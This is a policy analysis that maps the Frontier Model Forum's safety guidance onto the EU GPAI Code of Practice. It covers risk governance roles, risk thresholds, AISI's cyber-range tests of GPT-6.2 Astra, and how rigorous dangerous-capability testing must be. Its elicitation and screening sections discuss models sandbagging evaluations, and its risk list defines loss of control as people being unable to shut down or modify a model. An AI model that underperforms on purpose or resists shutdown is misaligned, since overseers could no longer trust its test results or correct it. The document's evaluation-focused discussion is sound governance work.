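Measure 8.1 makes a good worked example because both the Forum and the EU have published something on the subject. Signatories must clearly define who is responsible for systemic risk across all levels of the organisation. The measure names four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means overseeing the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents.
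- **Support and monitoring** means helping the people who run those processes and checking on their work.
- **Assurance** means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the processes are adequate.

In the watch-repair example, the head of research might own the risk that the model enables beginners to repair watches. A chief risk officer who isn't responsible for releasing products would check that the trial took place and that somebody acted on the result. The head of internal audit would tell the board's risk committee whether such trials managed the risk well enough, and the committee would oversee the whole arrangement.

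The measure requires a signatory to spread the four responsibilities across its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors, as suits its structure. If the signatory also meets a set of more specific conditions, the Code presumes that it has fulfilled the measure. One condition is that the executive who supports and monitors the risk work is not also responsible for research, product development or other core business that may produce the risk. Smaller companies can give oversight mainly to one board member instead of a committee.

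A company that misses one of these conditions loses the presumption, but it can still comply with the measure by showing in some other way that its responsibilities are clear and suitable. The mapping should keep the two routes separate, or the officer may report a breach where the company has only chosen the harder one.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the whole commitment but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). After comparing the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, it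 sets out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

These methods can settle practical questions. One condition for the presumption is that the company gives oversight to "a specific committee" of the board or to a suitable independent body. On the ordinary meaning, a full board that discusses AI risk occasionally would probably not qualify. The surrounding text adds an easily missed requirement in Measure 1.1 that the company describe the allocation in its framework. The purpose helps to explain why the monitoring executive can't also run product development, since a person whose job is to ship the model has a reason to find it safe.

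The report's legal weight is less clear. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance, but the European Commission presents the report as the answer to a research question, with recommendations, and that may not count as guidance. A company would be wise to follow the report or record why it hasn't, without assuming that a completed checklist binds the AI Office.

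### Grading the Forum's brief

The elements below follow the wording of Measure 8.1, including the conditions for the presumption, and the related requirement in Measure 1.1. A signatory should also work through the Commission's more detailed checklist. The grades apply only to the Forum's 2024 brief.

| Element | Closest text in the brief | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company clearly defines responsibilities across all its levels | Frameworks indicate internal accountability and governance arrangements | Partly met | The brief names no levels or roles |
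| A board committee or suitable independent body has oversight | Frameworks should specify internal and external oversight mechanisms, "as appropriate" | Partly met | The mechanism need not involve the board or an independent body |
| Executives who run research or products own the risks and delegate tasks to managers | None beyond the general mention of accountability | Absent | No executive has to answer for a risk |
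| At least one executive supports and monitors the risk processes | Companies outline how they will monitor the adequacy of safeguards | Absent | The text covers the activity but puts nobody in charge of it |
| That executive does not also run research or product development | None | Absent | The brief has no rule on conflicting roles |
| A designated party, with an internal audit function or equivalent, gives the board or an independent body assurance | Frameworks may list commitments on internal compliance and should specify external oversight, "as appropriate" | Partly met | Compliance with a framework doesn't show that the framework is adequate, and nobody has to report to the board |
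| The framework describes the allocation | Frameworks cover accountability and oversight, but compliance commitments can sit in other governance documents | Partly met | A company could leave the details out of its framework |

No element is graded "met". The grade for assurance is the most debatable. The brief gets some credit because an external oversight mechanism might include an auditor who reports to the board, but a stricter grader could reasonably choose "absent".

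The result is less damning than it looks, because the Frontier Model Forum published the brief eight months before the final Code and wrote it with the Seoul commitments in mind. The brief's footnotes match each component to one or more of those commitments, so it is itself a mapping, but to voluntary promises instead of legal duties. The Forum also called the brief a "preliminary consensus" and said that future briefs would cover governance in more depth. However, its list of publications up to July 2026 has no title devoted to internal governance or the allocation of responsibility. The nearest is the 2025 technical report on third-party assessments, which concerns people outside the company.

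A company therefore can't rely on this brief to show that it meets Measure 8.1. It can cite the brief as evidence that Forum members agreed on the need for governance and oversight, but it needs another source for the specific roles.

METR's template is much closer. The August 2025 version assigns all four responsibilities and keeps the monitoring executive separate from the business. Its one small gap is that it doesn't require whoever is responsible for assurance to have the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent, which is a condition of the presumption. The role can go to a chief audit executive, head of internal audit or "relevant sub-committee", so a company that chose the sub-committee and had no audit staff would follow the template without meeting the condition.

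*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses that gap by arguing for internal audit as a way to carry out Commitment 8. It lets companies adapt the function to their governance, risk appetite and security needs, so the officer's entry needs more detail than "we have internal audit". The mapping should record whether the auditors examine the systemic-risk processes and whether their findings reach the board.

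Scores from outside graders can't replace this matching, even when the criteria sound similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes criteria for a risk executive with sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI governance, and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. It also includes a criterion for a central risk team, which Measure 8.1 doesn't require, so a company without one could lose points and still satisfy the Code. A company could also score well overall while failing on a single element, such as the separation of roles.

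Suppose the watch company now fills every gap in its own framework. It names the head of research as owner, a chief risk officer as monitor, a head of internal audit for assurance and a board committee for oversight. All seven elements are marked "met" for the text. The officer asks for evidence and finds that the committee has met twice and the auditors have reviewed the beginner trial. But the chief risk officer took over product development in a reorganisation last spring. The framework is still marked "met" for the separation of roles, but the company no longer satisfies that condition and can't use the presumption until it appoints someone else.

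## Choosing the risks to test and setting thresholds

A safety framework needs a list of risks and a threshold for each. The Forum's and the Code's lists overlap only partly, and the Forum's thresholds are usually too loosely worded to serve as the Code's risk tiers without further work.

### The two lists of risks

A signatory of the Code must assess four risks for each of its systemic-risk models, whatever its own threat modelling turns up. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls them specified systemic risks:

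- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power.

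The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, part of its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series, lists three domains on which consensus is emerging: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. The report recommends frameworks for risks where the model adds danger beyond existing tools and there is a credible path to severe, widespread harm that could be sudden or irreversible.

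Manipulation is not among the three domains, and the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications up to July 2026 includes no title about it. The June 2025 report doesn't explain the omission, but its criteria suggest a reason. It describes the risks in frameworks as ones that most jurisdictions acknowledge, whereas views of other AI risks might vary by culture. People disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, and its harm may build up over months.

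The closest match to manipulation risk in the Forum's documents is one of Meta's cyber thresholds, which concerns widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Fraudsters manipulate their victims, so a test for that threshold might be partly reusable for manipulation, but it wouldn't cover the Code's concern with democratic processes.

One member, Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, went further on its own in September 2025 by adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still has a section on harmful manipulation. Another signatory could borrow from that section, but would be citing one company's policy instead of a shared practice.

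The table uses the same grades as the comparison for Measure 8.1. They show how far a company that followed only the Forum's texts would have identified each risk and set a threshold for it.

| Risk in the Code | Closest Forum text | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A consensus threshold for helping non-experts create biological threats | Partly met | An agreed threshold for helping experts; accidents |
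| Cyber offence | Two consensus thresholds, for helping non-experts and for autonomous attacks | Partly met | Agreement on how well defended the target must be; a threshold for helping skilled attackers |
| Loss of control | A domain called advanced autonomous behaviour | Partly met | Any agreed threshold; a framework can also leave the domain out |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Absent | The whole risk |

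CBRN is the closest match. The gap on experts matters because the Code covers models that make an attack more harmful, as well as those that make it easier to carry out. A company can fill this gap by drawing on other members' frameworks, since Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had thresholds for more skilled actors by May 2025. "Partly met" is a generous rating for loss of control, because the Forum said that established ways of assessing the risk were lacking.

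### How the Forum describes thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no such records. A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, and an outcome-based threshold by a harmful result the model would make possible.

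Most companies use capability thresholds, and the Forum defends them as a compromise. A model's capabilities indicate its danger more directly than the compute used to train it does, and they are easier to measure than risk.

The June 2025 report adds that companies usually apply two thresholds in sequence. They first use an enabling capability threshold to determine whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. They then use a second threshold to determine whether they can safely release the model, or train it further, with the safeguards in place. In the watch-repair example, repairing 14 of 20 watches might put the model past the first threshold. The company would then need to judge whether refusal training and account monitoring reduced the danger enough to meet the second.

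The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the Forum's members had converged on one core threshold for biology. A model reaches it if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum reported that nobody had agreed on what "significant" means, and that it remained unclear which combination of test results would show that a model had reached the threshold.

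The members also disagreed about what to compare a new model with. In May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was currently available. Suppose that 5% of beginners could repair a watch with the tools of 2021, 40% can do it with today's tools, and 50% can do it with a new model. The model adds 45 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 10 over today's. Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same trial and disagree about whether the increase is "significant".

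The Forum's February 2026 cyber report, in its series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, identifies two core thresholds for a model: significantly enabling people with limited expertise to conduct sophisticated cyberattacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human intervention. "Significantly" is as vague here as in biology. Several companies also refer to "hardened" or fully patched targets, but the Forum acknowledged that there is little consensus on which security practices count as best practice, so two companies may use "hardened" to describe different kinds of networks.

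### The Code's tiers and acceptance decision

Commitment 4 of the Code also has two stages. The signatory first defines systemic risk tiers, which resemble the Forum's enabling capability thresholds, and then decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The tiers must refer to model capabilities, must be measurable, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. For most risks, a signatory can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks. So every signatory needs a measurable capability tier for manipulation, the only specified risk on which the Forum offers no help.

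Most of the Forum's consensus wording would not count as measurable. For example, "the model significantly helps beginners to repair watches" describes a capability but gives no way to tell when the model has it. A usable tier might be "beginners with the model succeed at least 40 percentage points more often than beginners with a search engine". The company would have to justify the 40-point threshold, and neither the Forum nor the Code provides a figure.

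The signatory then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and people getting round the safeguards. In a small trial, it also has to allow for chance. If 9 of 20 beginners succeed with the model and 3 of 20 without it, the difference is 30 percentage points, which is below the 40-point tier, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 57 points. A company that released the model because 30 seemed safely below 40 would have left almost no margin. It could instead recruit more beginners or treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

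The signatory may proceed only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. Until then it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The Forum's second threshold is similar, but the June 2025 report doesn't cover the overall risk. A signatory that assessed the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy separately would still have to consider them together.

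The Code also requires signatories to estimate how probable and how severe each harm is. It accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical", which makes this less demanding than the risk threshold that the Forum considers too difficult for now. The Code leaves each signatory to choose what level of risk is acceptable. The Forum thinks companies shouldn't make that choice alone, because it depends on public values and needs wide discussion.

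### Would other companies rate GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI did?

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published test results for two OpenAI models. The results make it easier to compare the companies' cyber thresholds. AISI had built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could break into a carefully designed network that had no planted way in.

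Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

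AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but they don't show that a member of the public could get the same help, or that the models would succeed with a security team watching.

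OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest level for cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that level, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. This is roughly how a safety margin should work, since OpenAI acted before it was sure.

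By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra had crossed the Forum's first threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged the safeguards sufficient, which met the Forum's second threshold, and released the model two days later.

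AISI found that its results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Readers can use the Forum's cyber report to consider what the other members would have concluded. The last column applies each company's wording to the Zero Energy result. Of these companies, only OpenAI has published such a rating for these models.

| Company | Cyber threshold, as of February 2026 | Does the Zero Energy result reach it? |
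|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help beyond public research or tools that lets a moderately skilled person find and exploit new, high-value vulnerabilities | Probably, if the flaws count as new and high-value |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | Probably, but the test had no defenders to detect an intrusion |
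| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Unclear without an estimate of the harm |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a corporate-scale network protected by best practice | Probably, but the risk rating also depends on the release and on what other models can do |
| Microsoft | Critical: helping a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or letting a well-resourced expert use novel strategies against hardened targets | Probably |
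| OpenAI | Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Yes, mainly on the second condition |

Two of these companies have since revised their policies. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 eleven days after the Forum's report, and had issued four further versions by July. In April, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A model like Astra might therefore trigger an assessment at Google DeepMind even if it were unclear whether the model had reached the critical level.

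Most of the companies would probably treat this capability as serious, but they wouldn't all rate it the same way. OpenAI and Microsoft distinguish "High" from "Critical", while Amazon and Anthropic each had a single cyber threshold in the February table. Google would need a further estimate, and Meta's rating depends on whether the model enables something "net new". If another developer's model could already break into such a network, a later model with the same ability might get a lower rating under Meta's framework.

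A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that "Critical" means the same thing for every developer. The test results are easier to compare than the labels, and would be easier still if every developer's models were tested on the same range. AISI expects to test models from other laboratories.

The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The cyber levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as listed by the Forum, stop at "Critical", so OpenAI now also needs a higher cyber tier for the Astra models, either in that framework or in the separate one it wrote with the Code in mind.

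### Forecasting when a model will reach the next tier

A signatory also needs that higher tier for the forecasts that Measure 1.1 requires. It can state a forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution. It must also make its best efforts to gather relevant information from models already in use.

In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce discussed pooled forecasts, which the Code allows. A pooled forecast can correct for one company's optimism and spare smaller signatories some of the work. But it only helps if every company forecasts the same event. Companies can't usefully average their dates for reaching "Critical" when they define the word differently. They could instead forecast a shared milestone, such as the first model to solve a particular cyber range, and each work out what it means for their own tiers.

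The median can also hide important information that only one company has. Suppose five companies put the chance of a watch-repairing model by June at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 80%. The median is 30%, but the fifth company may have chosen 80% because it has seen early results from its own training run. If so, it couldn't reasonably give the AI Office the median as its own estimate. Each signatory should start from the pooled figure and adjust it for what only that company knows.

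AISI's experience with its Zero Energy range is a reason not to rely heavily on any of these dates. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it when first tested on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

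The March discussion also covered scenarios for manipulation. The Code requires scenarios for every identified risk, and without one a company can't tell which capability to measure. A company might imagine a model that poses as hundreds of constituents and writes to a minister for months to change one decision. That scenario would call for a test of long conversations in which participants didn't know they were dealing with an AI, because a quiz about persuasion techniques would reveal little about the danger. If the signatories agreed on a few such scenarios, they would have some shared practice on manipulation that the Forum hasn't provided.

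### When a rival's model already carries the risk

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released, or is about to release, an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. These provisions are called marginal-risk clauses because they concern the risk a model adds to what already exists. The Forum's June 2025 report describes several of them.

OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another company had verifiably released a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It had to confirm that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's exception could apply earlier, when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent measures, but it promised to keep the more conservative safeguards and to press for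 regulation. Google wrote more generally that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

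The case for such clauses is that a company acting alone may give up a great deal and prevent very little harm. If beginners can already learn to repair watches from a rival's unprotected model, a developer won't stop them by refusing to help. It may also lose customers to that rival and have less influence on the industry's behavior. The Forum also doubts that developers could keep to a fixed historical standard indefinitely without industry-wide or international rules.

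The main objection is what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, 15% of beginners might be able to repair a watch, and every company might accept a model that adds no more than 5 percentage points to the success rate already possible. If ten models then arrive one after another and each adds 3 points, every company stays within its limit, but the success rate rises to 45%. Measured against the original 15%, the second model would already have exceeded the limit.

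The clauses also give the least careful developer influence over everyone else's standards. A company that invokes one has to judge a competitor's model and safeguards, often with little inside information, and has a commercial reason to find them poor. Anthropic's wording made this harder, because whether its clause applied could depend on a prediction about an unreleased model. A second dangerous model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first, because an attacker who fails to get past one company's safeguards can try the other's.

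*Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It says the clauses concern advancing a model's capabilities in response to competitors. CADE's second account, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, says they concern changing a company's approach to safety. Neither says what would count as exceptional.

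The Code leaves little room for arguments based on marginal risk. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities includes those that merely match the most advanced models, which weakens any argument that harm which would happen anyway doesn't "stem from" a signatory's model. The Code does allow lighter treatment for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", but a rival's dangerous model is unlikely to qualify, because the signatory must have enough insight into the reference model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The clearest concession to marginal risk is that a signatory needn't protect a model against theft under Commitment 6 if anyone can already download a more capable one.

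A marginal-risk clause is therefore safest when it prompts a company to reassess a model and the company still has to show that the risks are acceptable. Suppose another signatory develops a model that can also solve Zero Energy and wants to release it with weaker safeguards because Astra is already on the market. AISI tested Astra with its cyber safeguards off, but OpenAI sells it with them on. So the signatory would have to compare what attackers could do with its model, as released, to what they can do with the public version of Astra.

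## Running dangerous-capability tests to the legal standard

The Forum covers testing mainly in its April 2025 report on frontier capability assessments. The Code covers the same work in Measure 3.2, which requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and in Appendices 3.1 (scientific rigour), 3.2 (elicitation) and 3.4 (staff and resources). A signatory must meet these rules in the full assessment it carries out before putting a model on the market.

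### How the Forum's guidance developed

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from July 2024, gave general advice based on interviews and workshops with its members' safety experts. It recommended that testers consult specialists on each risk, test the whole product as well as the model inside it, vary the wording of prompts, and consider both ordinary users and attackers. It also recommended that, in many cases, they measure how much a model adds beyond what a web search provides. The brief didn't set an order for these steps or a minimum for any of them.

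Two taxonomies followed in December 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's general taxonomy sorts tests by method (benchmarks, red teaming and controlled trials) and by objective. A maximal capability evaluation tests the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation tests what users can still get the model to do once safeguards are in place, and an uplift study measures how much the model improves people's performance.

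The biological taxonomy uses the same three methods and divides the subject into scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and automated processes. The Frontier Model Forum attached a list of 18 public documents on biological tests. Twelve involved benchmarks and only six involved controlled studies with human participants.

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report arranged such tests into a procedure. The Forum intended the report to describe the whole field, and its wording gives some idea of how far the members agree. It usually uses "most" and "typically" for practices the members share, and "some developers" and "may" for optional ones. The grades below use the same criterion as for Measure 8.1, so each "may" counts against the report.

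| Step | Rule in the Code | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Scenarios and state-of-the-art risk modelling for every identified risk (Measures 2.2 and 3.3) | Partly met | Nothing on manipulation |
| Choice of tests | Methods that suit the model and the risk, including open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) | Partly met | A company may stop at automated benchmarks |
| Screening | Lighter tests at trigger points, and a full assessment before release (Measure 1.2) | Partly met | Some models can skip the full assessment |
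| Elicitation that matches attackers | Appendix 3.2 | Met | Testers calibrate their effort to what relevant attackers could achieve |
| Elicitation that matches expected use | Appendix 3.2 | Partly met | The tools in the test need not match those in the product |
| Preventing deliberate underperformance | Appendix 3.2 | Partly met | Only some developers had countermeasures |
| Baselines and interpretation | Internal and external validity (Appendix 3.1) | Partly met | Error margins are optional |
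| Repeatability | Reproducibility (Appendix 3.1) | Absent | Nothing on letting other people repeat a test |
| Staff and resources | Appendix 3.4 | Partly met | No qualifications for testers |
| Time | Appendix 3.4 | Partly met | The usual period is shorter than the Code's |

### Threat models and types of assessment

An assessment starts from a threat model. The developer picks broad areas of risk and works with specialists to write scenarios of how serious harm could occur. These scenarios determine what the tests should measure. The Frontier Model Forum's members agree on this approach, but the April 2025 report leaves open how many scenarios a company needs and whom it should consult. The Forum's February 2026 cyber report gives more specific advice: companies should write down their assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, look for the steps where attackers usually get stuck,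 and consider linking each threat to a particular test.

The Code also requires a company to draw on information from outside its own tests when designing them. The European Commission's text lists literature reviews, incident databases and expert interviews as examples. A company that followed the Forum would probably have most of this information for weapons and cyberattacks, but would have to start from scratch on manipulation.

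The April 2025 report then describes three types of assessment.

| Assessment | What the company wants to know | Usual methods | Watch-repair version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Is the model weaker than, or similar to, one that the company already considers safe? | Benchmarks | Compare its exam score with last year's model |
| Bottleneck | Can the model remove an obstacle that stops most people from causing the harm? | Benchmarks, red teaming and sometimes controlled trials | Test whether it can talk a beginner through refitting the balance wheel, where most beginners fail |
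| Threat simulation | How much does the model help with a large part of the task from start to finish? | Controlled trials, or autonomous attacks on test systems | Run the weekend trial with 40 beginners |

In principle, a company moves to the next assessment in the table only when the cheaper one can't show that the risk is low. If the new model scores higher than last year's, the company tests whether it can get beginners past the balance wheel. If it can, the company runs the weekend trial. In practice, companies often run several types of assessment at once. The Forum leaves the choice to them and accepts that other methods may be equally valid if they rigorously connect the evidence to a conclusion about safety.

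A bottleneck assessment works only if the experts have identified the right bottleneck. If beginners actually fail because they order the wrong spare parts, a model that is bad with balance wheels but good at identifying parts could be judged harmless. The Forum acknowledges this weakness. Measure 3.2 offers some protection because it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which red teams can do.

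The members have less in common in their individual tests, although Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols and tools". The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report lists nine public benchmarks that appear in members' documents. Seven appear in only one member's documents, and none appears in those of more than three of the six members. The list is incomplete and companies also have private tests, but it gives little support for the claim that the industry has a standard set of cyber tests. A company could more easily argue that it follows a common method.

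### Cheap screening before costly tests

A developer with many training runs can't fully assess each one. Some developers skip the procedure for models below a compute threshold, unless a model has a worrying specialty, such as being trained mainly on biological sequences. During larger runs, they may track benchmark scores or perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An unusual jump is a reason to start fuller tests early. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an unexpectedly low score can also justify investigation, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

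This fits well with Measure 1.2, which exempts the lighter tests at trigger points from Appendix 3. For example, a developer could run an automated monitoring test after every 10% of training, even if nobody had checked the test's statistical power.

According to the Forum, developers typically skip the capability assessment for a model they expect to score well below the frontier on general benchmarks. But a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can be well behind the frontier and still belong to the EU's systemic-risk class. Its developer would then have to complete the full assessment before release, regardless of how the model was expected to score.

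The Code gives some relief to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but its test is stricter than the Forum's. The Forum accepts evidence that the new model is "broadly less performant". Appendix 2.2 of the Code requires the new model's scores on all relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks to be lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. A model that scored lower on nine benchmarks but six points higher on the tenth might pass the Forum's comparison. To pass the Code's, the company would have to show that the six points were a minor gain that didn't materially increase the risk. The new model must also have no materially different risk scenario and no known difference, such as a new tool, that could make it more dangerous. Even if a model meets these conditions, Measure 3.2 contains no exception for it, and the relief mainly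 concerns outside evaluation and publication.

### Elicitation

Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model scores 20% on the watch exam. The testers read its answers and discover that it refused a third of the questions and that its parts catalogue crashed throughout. Once they fix both problems, it scores 60%.

The Forum's members broadly agree that testers should find out what a relevant attacker could get from the model under good conditions. Testers work with the people who fine-tuned the model and often use a version that rarely refuses, since even attackers with modest resources can get around refusals. They distinguish between failures that a better prompt would fix, failures that only some attackers could overcome, and real limits on what the model can do. They also allow for some improvement after release, because users often find better techniques within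 months.

Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and sets two minimums. The first is that testers match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the company's risk scenarios. The Forum's text is close enough to this to be rated "met", the only such rating in the table. Each company still decides which attackers are relevant, and that can change the result, because a person who copies a jailbreak from an online forum will get less out of a model than a group that can fine-tune a stolen copy.

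The second minimum is that the test match the model's expected use, including the tools and scaffolding that customers are likely to have. Scaffolding is software that helps a model work through a long task, for instance by letting it keep notes and retry failed steps. The Forum's members try to test a version very similar to the one they will release. The April 2025 report also notes that internet access changes a model's performance, but it doesn't include a recommendation to match the test to the product. The European Commission lists this part of Appendix 3.2 among the provisions covering agentic use, so a company that sells an agent would be unwise to test the model only as a chatbot.

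The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) supports the same conclusion for biology. It warns that an agent combined with specialised tools may have capabilities that aren't apparent when testers evaluate the agent and the tools separately. The brief is preliminary, but it makes testing the model without its tools harder for a Forum member to defend.

The Code also requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In April 2025 the Forum listed checking low scores for sandbagging as good practice. It added that models didn't yet seem to sandbag significantly on their own, and that only some developers had begun to use countermeasures, such as cross-checking answers. That level of checking is too little to rely on now that models more often notice when they are being tested.

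### Testing in other languages

English-only tests can also understate what a model can do. A model that struggles with English questions about an old Swiss watch may do better in French or German if its training data included the original manuals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026, states that much technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

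The brief proposes that companies test languages in tiers, with full tests for the highest-priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum safety standard for languages with little training data. Companies would set priorities by threat as well as by number of speakers. Native speakers would do the adversarial testing, and people who know both the language and the subject would design and grade the tests. Such people are scarce in CBRN fields, so finding them is probably the hardest part of the proposal.

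Translating an English test is cheaper than writing a new one, but the translation may be unnatural or shift the meaning, and a model that saw the English questions in training may already know the answers. Automatic grading can also fail. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, AI graders disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, especially Japanese and Telugu. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends validating an AI grader separately for each language and reporting results by language instead of as one average.

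Appendix 3.2 doesn't mention languages, but the EU has 24 official ones, and a company that sells a model throughout the Union must expect people to use it in many of them. If the company tests only in English, it should be able to explain why the results are a good guide to the other languages. The brief leaves the choice of languages to each company, so it gives no safe minimum.

### What eight companies disclosed about elicitation

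In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' disclosures about elicitation, for one model each, with Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information for three of the companies.

| Company and model | CBRN tests | Cyber tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts on long-form virology questions, extended thinking, tools, prompts revised after failures, versions without refusals | Flexible token limits, scaffolding, a code editor and a terminal | Extended thinking in alignment tests |
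| OpenAI, GPT-5 | No technique tied specifically to these tests | 12 attempts at some tasks, tools | Repeated attempts in tests of AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt engineering, such as open-ended conversations | Scaffolding, tools, 10 to 50 attempts, prompt engineering | Scaffolding in tests of machine-learning research and deceptive alignment |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok 4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

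OpenAI also disclosed that it used specially trained versions, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", but didn't specify in its system card which tests it used them for. A reader therefore can't tell whether a low score on a biology test came from a model without refusals or from one that had declined to answer.

Even the three fuller entries list techniques without showing that the testing effort met the legal minimum, which is to match what an attacker could do. None of them names a specific measure against sandbagging or mentions a test for manipulation.

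"Not mentioned" covers only public documents, so a company with that entry may still have done elicitation. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also hadn't signed the Code. The blank entry is more of a concern for xAI, which signed the safety chapter, though Grok 4 came out shortly before the EU duties began to apply. The comparison is a year old, and all eight companies have released newer models since. It is most useful as a guide to what a good disclosure contains.

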